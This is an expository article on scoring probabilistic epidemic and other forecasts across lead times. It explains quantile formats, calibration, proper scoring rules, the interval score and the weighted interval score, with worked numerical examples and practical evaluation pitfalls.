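# Scoring probabilistic forecasts at several lead times with the interval score, coverage and bias

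## Forecasts at several lead times and what makes one good

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future quantity, such as next week's hospital admissions or next year's inflation, instead of giving a single expected value. Weather services, central banks and public health agencies routinely issue such forecasts, often for several future dates at once. Checking them against outcomes is called forecast evaluation in statistics and verification in meteorology. This is harder than checking a single-number forecast because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one value. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to more than 142 admissions and 150 people are admitted, the forecast may still have been good. Judging forecast quality therefore requires many forecasts and outcomes, which evaluators commonly summarise with three measures: the interval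 score, the empirical coverage of the prediction intervals, and directional bias.

### A weekly forecast for one to four weeks ahead

Epidemic forecasting is a convenient example because it has a standard routine. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) runs a forecasting hub, RespiCast, where independent teams submit forecasts of influenza-like illness, acute respiratory infection and COVID-19 for the next one to four weeks. Suppose such a team forecasts weekly hospital admissions in one region and submits the following invented numbers on Saturday 7 January 2023.

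| Horizon | Week ending | Median | 50% interval | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14 January | 120 | 110 to 131 | 101 to 142 |
| 2 weeks | 21 January | 126 | 108 to 146 | 94 to 167 |
| 3 weeks | 28 January | 130 | 104 to 161 | 84 to 196 |
| 4 weeks | 4 February | 132 | 98 to 175 | 74 to 225 |

The team makes the forecast on 7 January, using only what it knows then. This date is the *forecast origin*. The *horizon*, or lead time, is the number of time steps between the origin and the date being forecast. Here the step is a week, though *Defining modeling tasks*, a documentation page for organisers of forecast hubs, also allows days or months.

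Each row comes from a *predictive distribution*, F, which gives the team's probabilities for the possible numbers of admissions. A *quantile* is the value below which F puts a stated share of the probability. At a horizon of one week the 10% quantile is 101 and the 90% quantile is 142, so the team puts the chance of fewer than 101 admissions at 10%, and the chance of more than 142 also at 10%. The median is the 50% quantile. A *central prediction interval* runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile, where α is the probability outside the interval, split equally between the two sides. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the endpoints are the 10% and 90% quantiles.

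Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the format of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which asked each team for a median and eleven central intervals, at levels of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%. That makes 23 quantiles for every place and horizon. Earlier influenza forecasts gave a probability for each of a fixed set of bins. Bracher and colleagues point out that this works badly in a new outbreak, where counts differ enormously between places and nobody can sensibly fix the bins in advance. Quantiles avoid this problem because they don't require bins. In a sample file from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one forecast has its 1% quantile at 34, its 10% quantile at 44 and its 25% quantile at 50, and the same layout would work for counts in the tens of thousands.

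### Calibration and sharpness

The best possible forecast is the distribution G from which the outcome is drawn, so an ideal forecaster has F = G every time. But G is never observable. Each forecast has only one outcome, so evaluators have to look for properties they can check on pairs of forecasts and outcomes.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, judge a forecast by its calibration and sharpness. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall inside the 50% intervals and about 10% should fall below the 10% quantiles. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, call a forecast calibrated if nobody could tell the outcome from a random draw from the predictive distribution. *Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive distribution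 is. It depends only on the forecast, so one can measure it before the outcome is known.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows why calibration is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as the current state of the weather. They compared four imaginary forecasters. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the right distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the right distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth, named after the meteorologist Hamill, who had used a similar example, picks at random among three wrong forecasts: one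 too high by half a unit, one too low by half a unit, and one too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 50% intervals | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Average width of the 90% intervals | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

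The last column gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a whole predictive distribution and the outcome. The four forecasters' intervals contain practically the same share of outcomes. But the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's, and anyone planning around them would be much worse off.

This leads to the principle for which the 2007 paper is best known, that a forecaster should *maximise sharpness subject to calibration*. Among calibrated forecasters, the one with the narrowest distributions is preferable. The condition matters because a narrow forecast that is not calibrated can be a good deal worse than an uninformative one. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, adds to the same simulated world a forecaster who knows μ but always gets its sign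 wrong. This forecaster's intervals are exactly as narrow as the ideal forecaster's, but its 90% intervals would contain only about 54% of outcomes. The squared error of the forecast mean averages 5 for the sign-reversed forecaster, 2 for the climatological forecaster and 1 for the ideal forecaster.

Gneiting and colleagues also made a stronger conjecture, that being sharp subject to calibration is equivalent to being ideal. They deliberately stated it loosely because it was unclear how strict the calibration had to be. Calibration on average is not enough, as they showed by constructing a pair of forecasts, one too narrow and one too wide, whose errors offset each other so that the pair passes as calibrated, although its average variance is smaller than that of the true distributions. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, proved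 a weak form of the conjecture. According to Pohle, Tsyplakov then proved it in 2011 for a stricter notion, autocalibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow it. Tsyplakov doubted that this was of much practical use, because it presupposes perfectly autocalibrated forecasters. Pohle adds that real forecasters may have to give up some calibration to gain information, or the reverse. The principle describes the goal well, but it cannot rank a slightly overconfident forecaster against a slightly vague one, which requires a single number that penalizes both faults.

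### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(F, y) gives the forecast F a number once the outcome y is known. Conventions differ on whether high or low numbers are good; for the interval score, low is good. The rule is *proper* if its expected value is best when forecasters report what they truly believe. In notation, for a forecaster who believes that the outcome Y follows the distribution G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every alternative forecast F.

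If equality holds only for F = G, the rule is *strictly proper*, and a forecaster who reports anything other than their true belief gets a worse score in expectation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and credit McCarthy with first stating it clearly in 1956.

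FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, used an improper score for several seasons, a "multibin" version of the logarithmic score. The ordinary logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. The multibin version also counted the probability given to neighbouring outcomes, because a near miss was considered good enough for public health purposes. For the timing of the season's peak, it counted one week on either side. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, Bracher (2019) worked out how this affects a forecaster who is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely.

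| Week in which the peak occurs | Score for the honest report (one third each) | Score for claiming certainty of week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | log(1) = 0 |
| 4 | log(1) = 0 | log(1) = 0 |
| 5 | log(2/3) = −0.405 | log(1) = 0 |
| Expected score | −0.270 | 0 |

The forecaster does at least as well in every case, and better in two of the three, by claiming a certainty she does not have. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the honest report scores log(1/3), or −1.10, whichever week the peak comes, and the false claim scores minus infinity if it comes in week 3 or 5. Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts that a Los Alamos team had submitted for the 2016–17 season. The altered forecasts scored better at every horizon, −0.19 against −0.30 at one week and −0.84 against −0.89 at four, although the one-week distributions he plotted became rows of spikes with gaps between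 them, of no use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. The more likely danger was that teams would tune their models to whatever measure the organisers used and become overconfident without noticing. From the 2019–20 season the challenge went back to counting a single bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's criticism and the exchange that followed.

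A proper score guarantees that the ideal forecaster wins in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Bracher and colleagues give an example with a single outcome, a count of 190. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and another has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The logarithmic score favours the first, whose longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. A proper score built from prediction intervals favours the second, whose quantiles were nearer to 190. The second verdict seems more sensible for hospital planning, because that forecast would have prompted more preparation, but this is a judgement about the consequences of errors and does not follow from the mathematics.

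### Why the horizons need separate treatment

In the invented submission above, the 80% interval is 41 admissions wide one week ahead and 151 wide four weeks ahead. A good forecaster's intervals normally widen like this, because more can happen in between and small uncertainties about growth compound. Suppose a region has 100 admissions this week, and the forecaster knows only that the weekly growth factor is constant and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The count will then be between 90 and 110 next week and between 66 and 146 in four weeks.

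For quantities that tend to return to an average, the growth has a limit. Pohle gives a formula for a simple case in which each value of a series, measured from its average, equals φ times the previous value plus fresh random noise, with φ between −1 and 1. The share of the variance that the best forecast can explain at horizon h is then φ to the power 2h. With φ = 0.9, this share is 81% at one step, 66% at two, 53% at three and 43% at four. If the noise is normal, the ideal 80% interval is about 1.7 times as wide at four steps as at one, and at long horizons it approaches the interval of the climatological forecast, which uses no information about the present.

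Real forecasts also tend to get worse as the lead time grows. Pohle found that the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and GDP growth carried considerable information at short horizons, declining gradually towards none at longer ones. The decline can be uneven: the score of the Los Alamos influenza forecasts fell from −0.30 at one week to −0.81 at two, then only slightly further at three and four weeks. A longer lead time can even be easier to forecast, as when a holiday disrupts reporting next week but not the week after.

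A single average over all horizons therefore mixes tasks of different difficulty, and the harder ones contribute most to it. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate the mean, above all for cumulative counts, where errors build up. They recommend inspecting the average separately by horizon. Suppose forecaster A has average penalties of 8, 18, 36 and 90 at one to four weeks, and forecaster B has 12, 24, 42 and 66. B has the better overall average, 36 against 38, but A was better at every horizon except four weeks. A hospital that draws up its rota two weeks ahead would be better served by A's forecasts.

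### What each of the three measures is for

The interval score measures overall quality by penalizing both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. It is proper, so it can rank forecasters. Empirical coverage shows whether the stated uncertainty was right, for example whether the 80% intervals held about 80% of the outcomes. Directional bias shows whether the forecasts leaned too high or too low. Neither coverage nor bias is a safe target by itself. A forecaster who issues an absurdly wide interval eight times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the other two times will achieve 80% coverage with useless forecasts. Coverage and bias are useful for diagnosis because, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note, a score can hide such things as the direction of a bias. For example, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), which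 covers two winters and 26 countries, finds that the hub's combined forecast scored better than a "no change" baseline in most countries and weeks, but that its prediction intervals tended to be too narrow.

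## Assembling forecasts that can be compared

Scores are comparable only if the forecasters had the same task and the same information. Most of the work in an evaluation is therefore choosing which forecasts to compare and which outcomes to score them against.

### One row for every quantile

The most convenient layout is a long table with one row for each combination of forecaster, forecast origin, horizon, target and quantile. The three rows below are from the invented one-week forecast of 7 January, assuming that 150 people were eventually admitted.

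| Forecaster | Region | Origin | Horizon | Week ending | Quantile | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | North | 7 January | 1 | 14 January | 0.1 | 101 | 150 |
| Team A | North | 7 January | 1 | 14 January | 0.5 | 120 | 150 |
| Team A | North | 7 January | 1 | 14 January | 0.9 | 142 | 150 |

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes this layout for a software package that several forecast hubs use. A single forecast consists of all the rows that match in every column except the quantile and its value. The paper advises deleting columns that do not help to identify a forecast, since a column whose entries vary from row to row would split one forecast into several.

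A submission with 23 quantiles and four horizons has 92 rows per region. A FluSight team that covers the 50 US states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the whole country sends 4,876 rows a week, so hubs check the files automatically. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) presents shared file standards and checking tools that nearly two dozen hubs now use. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, described in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023), checked that values rose from each quantile to the next, that counts were non-negative whole numbers, and that dates and places were consistent.

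Some errors get past such checks. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts of both new and cumulative cases from 13 teams. One week ahead, a team's forecast of cumulative cases should equal its forecast of new cases plus the last known total. Some teams' forecasts did not match in this way, and the submission system did not check for this.

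### Repeated origins and the data behind them

One origin gives only one outcome per horizon, so evaluators move the origin forward, usually one step at a time, and collect a new set of forecasts at each origin. Forecasters call this a rolling origin. The rule that a forecast uses only what was known at its origin applies to model settings as well as data. If developers tune a model on the whole season, its settings already depend on the weeks it is supposed to predict.

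Forecasts submitted in real time satisfy the rule automatically. Retrospective forecasts, which researchers produce afterwards for past dates, satisfy it only if someone has reconstructed what was known at the time, and Bracher and colleagues warn that such forecasts often give too optimistic a picture. Part of the difficulty is that health agencies publish incomplete counts and correct them later, so today's data for week 5 may differ from what a forecaster saw in week 5. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list incomplete first observations and regular reporting delays among the main problems of forecasting US hospital admissions. An accurate reconstruction needs an archive of old data releases, which sometimes doesn't exist. The forecasting group Delphi had no versions of one of its data sources from before spring 2024 and had to approximate the revisions.

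In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) evaluated both retrospective and real-time forecasts from their model. For the 2023–24 US influenza season, they made retrospective forecasts from finalised data, cut off at each forecast date, and compared them with forecasts that other teams had submitted in real time from unrevised data. Their retrospective forecasts ranked 5th of 33 on the weighted interval score (WIS), an average of interval scores at several levels. The forecasts they had submitted in real time that season ranked 24th of 27. They acknowledge that the retrospective comparison is biased, but the gap between the two ranks does not measure the bias, because the submitted forecasts came from an earlier version of the model. The following season, their real-time forecasts ranked 1st of 36 and their retrospective ones 8th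 of 43. It is safest to keep retrospective and real-time forecasts in separate comparisons.

### Which version of the outcome to use

Revisions also change the outcomes. Suppose the agency first reports 139 admissions for the week ending 14 January and later corrects the number to 150. The 80% interval from 101 to 142 contains the first figure but not the second, and the error of the median grows from 19 to 30, although the forecast is the same. Revisions may also affect the count from which the forecast starts. If the latest count available at the origin is 100 and its final value is 110, a forecaster who rightly expects no change will forecast 100 and be 10 too low at every horizon. Across many places, this reporting delay looks like forecast bias.

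A common solution is to score every forecast against a late, settled release of the data. For the 2023–24 influenza season, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used data published on 3 May 2024. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the model that won that season, used the 1 May release because hospitals no longer had to report influenza admissions after that date. Final data come closest to what happened, but scoring against them penalizes forecasters for reporting errors they could not see.

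For the European hub, Sherratt and colleagues instead removed forecasts from the week of any data point that a later release had changed by more than 5%, and from the week after it. They regard scoring against updated data as a valid alternative, and leave open whether forecasters ought to anticipate revisions. Removal spares forecasters an unfair penalty, but it also drops the weeks with the worst data, which health officials still had to deal with. A percentage threshold excludes forecasts over smaller corrections in places with low counts. A correction of two is 10% in a place with 20 admissions a week, while a correction of 40 is only 4% in a place with 1,000.

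Ray and colleagues scored all the forecasts against the final data, then checked the result by repeating the comparison without the cases in which a later revision had changed the latest available count by 10 admissions or more. Their model came first both times. Doing both comparisons is better than choosing one rule because it shows whether the choice affects the result.

Scoring against the data available at the time is appropriate for weighting forecasters by their past performance. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* does this because anyone combining forecasts in real time would have only those data.

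Where several sources record the same quantity, the evaluator also has to choose one. Bracher and colleagues named the ECDC's case counts as their main source in advance, then repeated every evaluation with counts from Johns Hopkins University and got much the same results. The choice can matter a great deal in weather forecasting, where the "outcome" is often an analysis, a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere produced by a model. *HealDA* (2026), which presents a machine-learning system for producing analyses, shows that changing only the reference can shift a forecast's apparent skill by nearly a day of lead time. A smooth analysis is easier to match, so forecasts score better against it whether or not they are more accurate. In the extreme case, a forecast and a reference that both equal the long-run average agree perfectly but contain no information about the weather on a given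 day. *HealDA* recommends a common, fixed reference that is not produced by machine learning.

### What "horizon 1" means

Horizon labels differ between projects and even between papers on the same project. In the 2023–24 FluSight season, teams submitted on Wednesdays, and the data released around noon that day ran to the previous Saturday. Ray and colleagues number the horizons from the week in progress, so horizon 0 ended three days after submission and horizon 3 ended 24 days after it. Because horizon 0 was already one week beyond the last observation, their model predicted the change over h + 1 weeks for horizon h.

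For the first few weeks of that season, FluSight also collected a forecast for the week that had just ended. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "horizon 1" whose true value was already public when teams submitted. This appears to be the forecast that Ray and colleagues label −1. Some teams copied the published number, while Meyer and colleagues made a real forecast, which could only score worse. CDC left that horizon out of its ranking. Including it would have rewarded teams for looking up a number and made every average over horizons overstate how good the forecasts were.

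The German and Polish study has a milder version of the problem. Teams used data up to Monday, and the target weeks ended on Saturday, so "one week ahead" meant five days and "two weeks ahead" meant twelve. The weeks began on Sunday, so the data already included two of the seven days in the first target. Anyone combining forecasts from several projects should store the date of the last available observation and the end date of the target, and calculate the lead time from those instead of relying on the label.

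### Matching by origin or by target date

Suppose a team forecasts one to four weeks ahead from ten weekly origins, weeks 1 to 10. Each horizon has ten forecasts, but the weeks they cover differ between horizons. The one-week forecasts are for weeks 2 to 11 and the four-week forecasts are for weeks 5 to 14. Only weeks 5 to 11 are forecast at all four horizons.

Suppose lead time has no effect on this team's penalty. The penalty is 10 for any forecast of weeks 2 to 11 and 40 for any forecast of weeks 12 to 14, when a new variant arrives.

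| Horizon | Target weeks | Average penalty, all ten forecasts | Average penalty, weeks 5 to 11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 to 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 weeks | 3 to 12 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 weeks | 4 to 13 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 weeks | 5 to 14 | 19 | 10 |

The calendar alone makes the forecasts in the third column appear to get worse with lead time.

Matching by target date removes this effect by keeping only the weeks that every horizon covers. This drops three forecasts at each horizon, which is a lot with ten origins but very little with 52, where 49 target weeks remain. Matching by origin keeps every forecast and is the natural way to assess how useful each week's submission was as a whole. It is also good enough for comparing two forecasters at the same horizon, provided both forecast from the same origins. Claims about how quality changes with lead time should use matching target dates.

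A fixed end date has a similar effect. The German and Polish study ran from 12 October to 19 December 2020 and had ten outcomes for one-week forecasts but nine for two-week forecasts, because the first target week had no two-week forecast.

Sometimes no common period exists, for instance when forecasters took part in different years. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, deals with this by running a simple reference model in every period and reporting

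skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of the reference).

A hard year raises both errors, so their ratio stays roughly stable. But a "no change" reference does well on a plateau and badly during rapid growth, so the ratio still depends partly on which of these the period contained.

### Missing forecasts

Teams join late, leave early, miss deadlines and cover only some places. In the European hub, 29 models submitted one-week case forecasts for Germany at some point, while only 12 submitted four-week forecasts for Liechtenstein. Random gaps do little harm to comparisons, but gaps are often not random.

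A forecaster can get a better average score by skipping the hard weeks. Suppose two forecasters are scored over ten weeks, seven easy and three hard. A has a penalty of 10 in each easy week and 50 in each hard one. B has a penalty of 12 in each easy week and would have 60 in each hard one, but skips those. A's average is 22 and B's is 12, although A is better in every week. On the seven weeks that both covered, A's average is 10 and B's is 12, which ranks them correctly. Skipping long horizons has the same effect. One model in the German and Polish study made forecasts only one week ahead, and an average over all horizons would have made it look better than it was.

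Bosse and colleagues therefore recommend counting the available forecasts first. Their example data contain four models, one of which has no case forecasts and another only 119 death forecasts where the others have 128. Evaluators then usually set a minimum share of forecasts that a model must have submitted. For the 2023–24 season, CDC required 75% of all forecasts, which left 28 of 36 models, whereas Ray and colleagues required two-thirds. A minimum only partly solves the problem, because a team can skip the hardest quarter of the weeks and still qualify.

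Bracher and colleagues gave each missing forecast the worst score that any other forecaster had obtained for that target, so that nobody could gain by skipping a week that was hard to predict. They reported no result for teams that missed more than a third of their forecasts. In the example above, B would receive 50 for each skipped week and average 23.4, worse than A's 22. The rule is harsh on a team that missed a deadline for technical reasons, and a single absurd forecast by someone else can increase the penalty. Comparing forecasters in pairs, on the forecasts they share, avoids assigning scores to missing forecasts.

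### Fixing the baseline and the rules in advance

A baseline gives scores a point of comparison, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% across the ten, and the ranking of the models also changed. None of the ten met all of the study's criteria for a good baseline.

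A "no change" baseline can take several forms. FluSight's starts from the latest count and collects all past week-to-week changes, plus the same changes with their signs reversed so that rises and falls balance. It then draws one change at random for each week ahead and adds them up. The median stays flat and the intervals widen with the horizon. The first baseline in the German and Polish study also carried the last value forward, but with the same spread at every horizon. If real uncertainty grows with lead time, such a baseline is too narrow at four weeks, and a forecaster may seem to improve relative to it at long horizons without any special skill there.

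There is evidence of this distortion in solar power forecasting. *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) estimates that skill is about 11 to 52 percentage points higher when the reference is plain persistence, which assumes that present conditions continue, than when it is a blend of a refined persistence forecast and the long-run average. The difference was largest for forecasts within the same day and smallest for the day ahead. Changing the baseline can therefore alter the apparent effect of lead time as well as the ranking of forecasters. A sensible baseline is one that a user might fall back on, with intervals that widen appropriately with lead time. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 guideline, calls for researchers to justify their choice of comparator.

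It is better to choose the baseline, interval levels, outcome data and rule for missing forecasts before seeing the scores, because an evaluator who has seen them can find a reason for almost any choice. Bracher and colleagues deposited their protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. It specified the main measure (the WIS), the main data source (ECDC counts), one baseline, and the worst-score rule for missing forecasts. They reported the absolute error and the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals as secondary measures.

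The researchers departed from their plan in two ways. They added two baselines later because they decided they also needed comparisons with methods that were simple but not completely naive. They also concentrated on one and two weeks ahead, because case forecasts beyond twelve days depended too much on government measures that nobody yet knew. This could have hidden poor results at long horizons, but the protocol had also promised forecasts for three and four weeks ahead, and the researchers published those scores in the supplement.

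## Computing the interval score

Once the forecasts and outcomes are in one table, an evaluator can score them one at a time. For a central prediction interval, the interval score (IS) depends on the lower end l, the upper end u, the outcome y, and α, the share of the probability outside the interval:

- IS = u − l, if y lies inside the interval
- IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below l
- IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above u

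The score is therefore the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it. In the invented forecast of 7 January, the 80% interval for the first week ran from 101 to 142, and the final count was 150 admissions. The width is 41, the outcome is 8 above the upper end and 2/α is 10, so the score is 41 + 80 = 121. The same interval would score 41 against the 139 admissions that the agency first reported. The penalty per admission outside the interval rises with the interval's level, from 4 at 50% to 10 at 80% and 100 at 98%.

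Bracher and colleagues trace the interval score to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score after the latter. Later papers usually take the formula from a 2007 article by Gneiting and Raftery. Some authors negate the score so that higher is better.

The penalty is for *overprediction* when the outcome is below the interval, because the forecast was too high, and for *underprediction* when the outcome is above it. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) swaps these labels. This doesn't change the total score, but anyone using the labels to correct a model would shift its forecasts in the wrong direction.

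### Why the penalty is 2/α

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Consider a forecaster deciding where to put the upper end of her interval. Raising u by one unit always costs her 1, because the interval becomes one unit wider. It also saves her 2/α whenever the outcome Y turns out to be above u. Her expected score therefore changes with u at the rate

1 − (2/α) × P(Y > u).

This rate is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. It is negative for lower u and positive for higher u, so this value of u minimizes the expected score. The same argument for the lower end gives P(Y < l) = α/2. Her best report is therefore the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles of the distribution she believes Y has, which is the central interval the evaluator asked for.

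Suppose a forecaster reports an 80% interval with an upper end of 130, and thinks there is a 15% chance of more than 130 admissions. Moving the end to 131 adds 1 to the score for width but reduces the expected penalty by about 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so she should move it. She should keep raising it until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%. If the penalty factor were 1/α instead of 2/α, she would stop when the chance was 20% on each side, and her best "80% interval" would be a 60% interval.

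*On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) points out that the interval score is strictly proper for the two reported quantiles but not for the whole distribution, because different distributions can share the same two quantiles. A forecaster with the right 10% and 90% quantiles but a badly misplaced median would get the best possible expected score on the 80% interval.

### Several intervals at once

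The weighted interval score (WIS) covers more of the distribution by combining intervals at several levels with the median. For K intervals and a median m,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½).

Suppose a forecast has a median of 105, a 50% interval from 98 to 115 and an 80% interval from 90 to 130, and the outcome is 140.

| Part of the forecast | Width | Missed by | Penalty | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
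|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | – | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 50% interval | 17 | 25 | 4 × 25 = 100 | 117 | 0.25 | 29.25 |
| 80% interval | 40 | 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 140 | 0.1 | 14 |

The weighted scores add up to 60.75. There are two intervals, so K + ½ is 2.5 and the WIS is 24.3.

The total splits into the same three parts as the interval score. The widths contribute (0.25 × 17 + 0.1 × 40) / 2.5 = 3.3, which is the *dispersion*. The penalties, including the error of the median, contribute (17.5 + 25 + 10) / 2.5 = 21.0, all of it underprediction. An outcome above the median cannot be below the lower end of any interval, so underprediction and overprediction penalties appear together only in averages over multiple forecasts.

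*Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) describes another way to compute the split. Scoring the forecast as if the outcome had equalled the forecast's median gives the dispersion, and the rest of the actual score is overprediction or underprediction. For the forecast above, the scores for several possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | IS, 50% interval | IS, 80% interval | WIS | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction |
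|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89 | 140 | 19.5 | 3.3 | 16.2 | 0 |
| 92 | 41 | 40 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 105 | 17 | 40 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 37 | 40 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 140 | 117 | 140 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 21.0 |

Above the median, each further admission adds 0.2 to the WIS up to 115, 0.6 from there to 130, and 1 beyond that. Above the highest quantile, the WIS therefore grows as fast as the absolute error of a single-number forecast. For an outcome of 140, a single-number forecast of 105 would have scored 35, compared with 24.3 for the full forecast with its intervals. For an outcome of 105, the single number would have scored 0 and the full forecast 3.3.

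### The WIS as an average over quantiles

The weights look arbitrary until one rewrites the WIS in terms of quantiles. The *quantile score*, also called the pinball loss, for a reported quantile q at level τ is

- 2τ × (y − q), if the outcome is above q
- 2(1 − τ) × (q − y), if the outcome is below q

For the 90% quantile, an outcome above q costs nine times as much per unit as an outcome below it. This is what induces a forecaster to put q where only a tenth of outcomes will be higher. In the worked example, the five quantiles have these scores:

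| Level | Quantile | Quantile score for an outcome of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 0.5 × 42 = 21 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 1 × 35 = 35 |
| 0.75 | 115 | 1.5 × 25 = 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 1.8 × 10 = 18 |

Their average is 121.5 / 5 = 24.3, the same as the WIS. The two are always equal because the interval score is the sum of the quantile scores of its two ends, divided by α. For the 80% interval, this gives (10 + 18) / 0.2 = 140. Multiplying by α cancels the division, so every quantile counts equally. The median gets half the weight one might expect because it is one quantile, while an interval has two.

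If one took the average over all levels from 0 to 1 instead of five, the result would be the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which appeared earlier in the comparison of four imaginary weather forecasters. Its usual definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. It measures how far the forecast's cumulative curve is from a step at the true value, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. In Bracher and colleagues' comparison of 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza season, the WIS based on 23 quantiles agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. The agreement is not exact, partly because the 23 levels are more closely spaced in the tails, which gives extreme outcomes slightly more weight.

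With few quantiles, the WIS depends noticeably on which ones the evaluator uses. In the worked example, the WIS is 31.2 with the median and the 50% interval, 21.0 with the median and the 80% interval, and 24.3 with all three. To compare forecasters, the evaluator must therefore score them on the same quantile levels. If one team submits 23 quantiles and another only seven, the evaluator should drop the levels that the second team lacks.

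Published values can also differ because the score is defined in different ways. An energy forecasting competition in 2014 used quantile scores without the factor of 2, which would give 12.15 here. An early version of the paper by Bracher and colleagues gave the median more weight and divided by K + 1, which would give 26.1. Bracher and colleagues changed this definition because it did not exactly equal the average quantile score.

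### What the score does not show

The interval score and the WIS are in the units of the target. If every forecast and outcome were ten times as large, the scores would be too, so a populous state can dominate a national average. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models on numerical questions, applies the interval score to logarithms because questions with large answers would otherwise dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues think some of this dominance is right, because they consider forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the percentage error is the same. Scoring on the original scale is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many deaths the forecasts missed in total, but it is less suitable for judging whether a method works in small places.

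An interval gets the same score for every outcome inside it. In the table above, the 80% interval scores 40 whether the outcome is 92, 105 or 120. With few forecasts, the average score of a single interval is therefore a coarse measure, since it stays flat for most weeks and jumps whenever there is a miss. The WIS changes more smoothly because it also includes the inner intervals and the median.

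Two forecasts can get the same interval score for opposite reasons. If the outcome is 140, an 80% interval from 90 to 130 scores 140, with 40 from width and 100 from the penalty. An 80% interval from 60 to 200 also scores 140, all of it from width. The first forecast was too confident, and the second was so vague that it was hardly any use. Because the total is the same in both cases, it is worth also reporting its three parts, which are the width and the penalties for outcomes below and above the interval.

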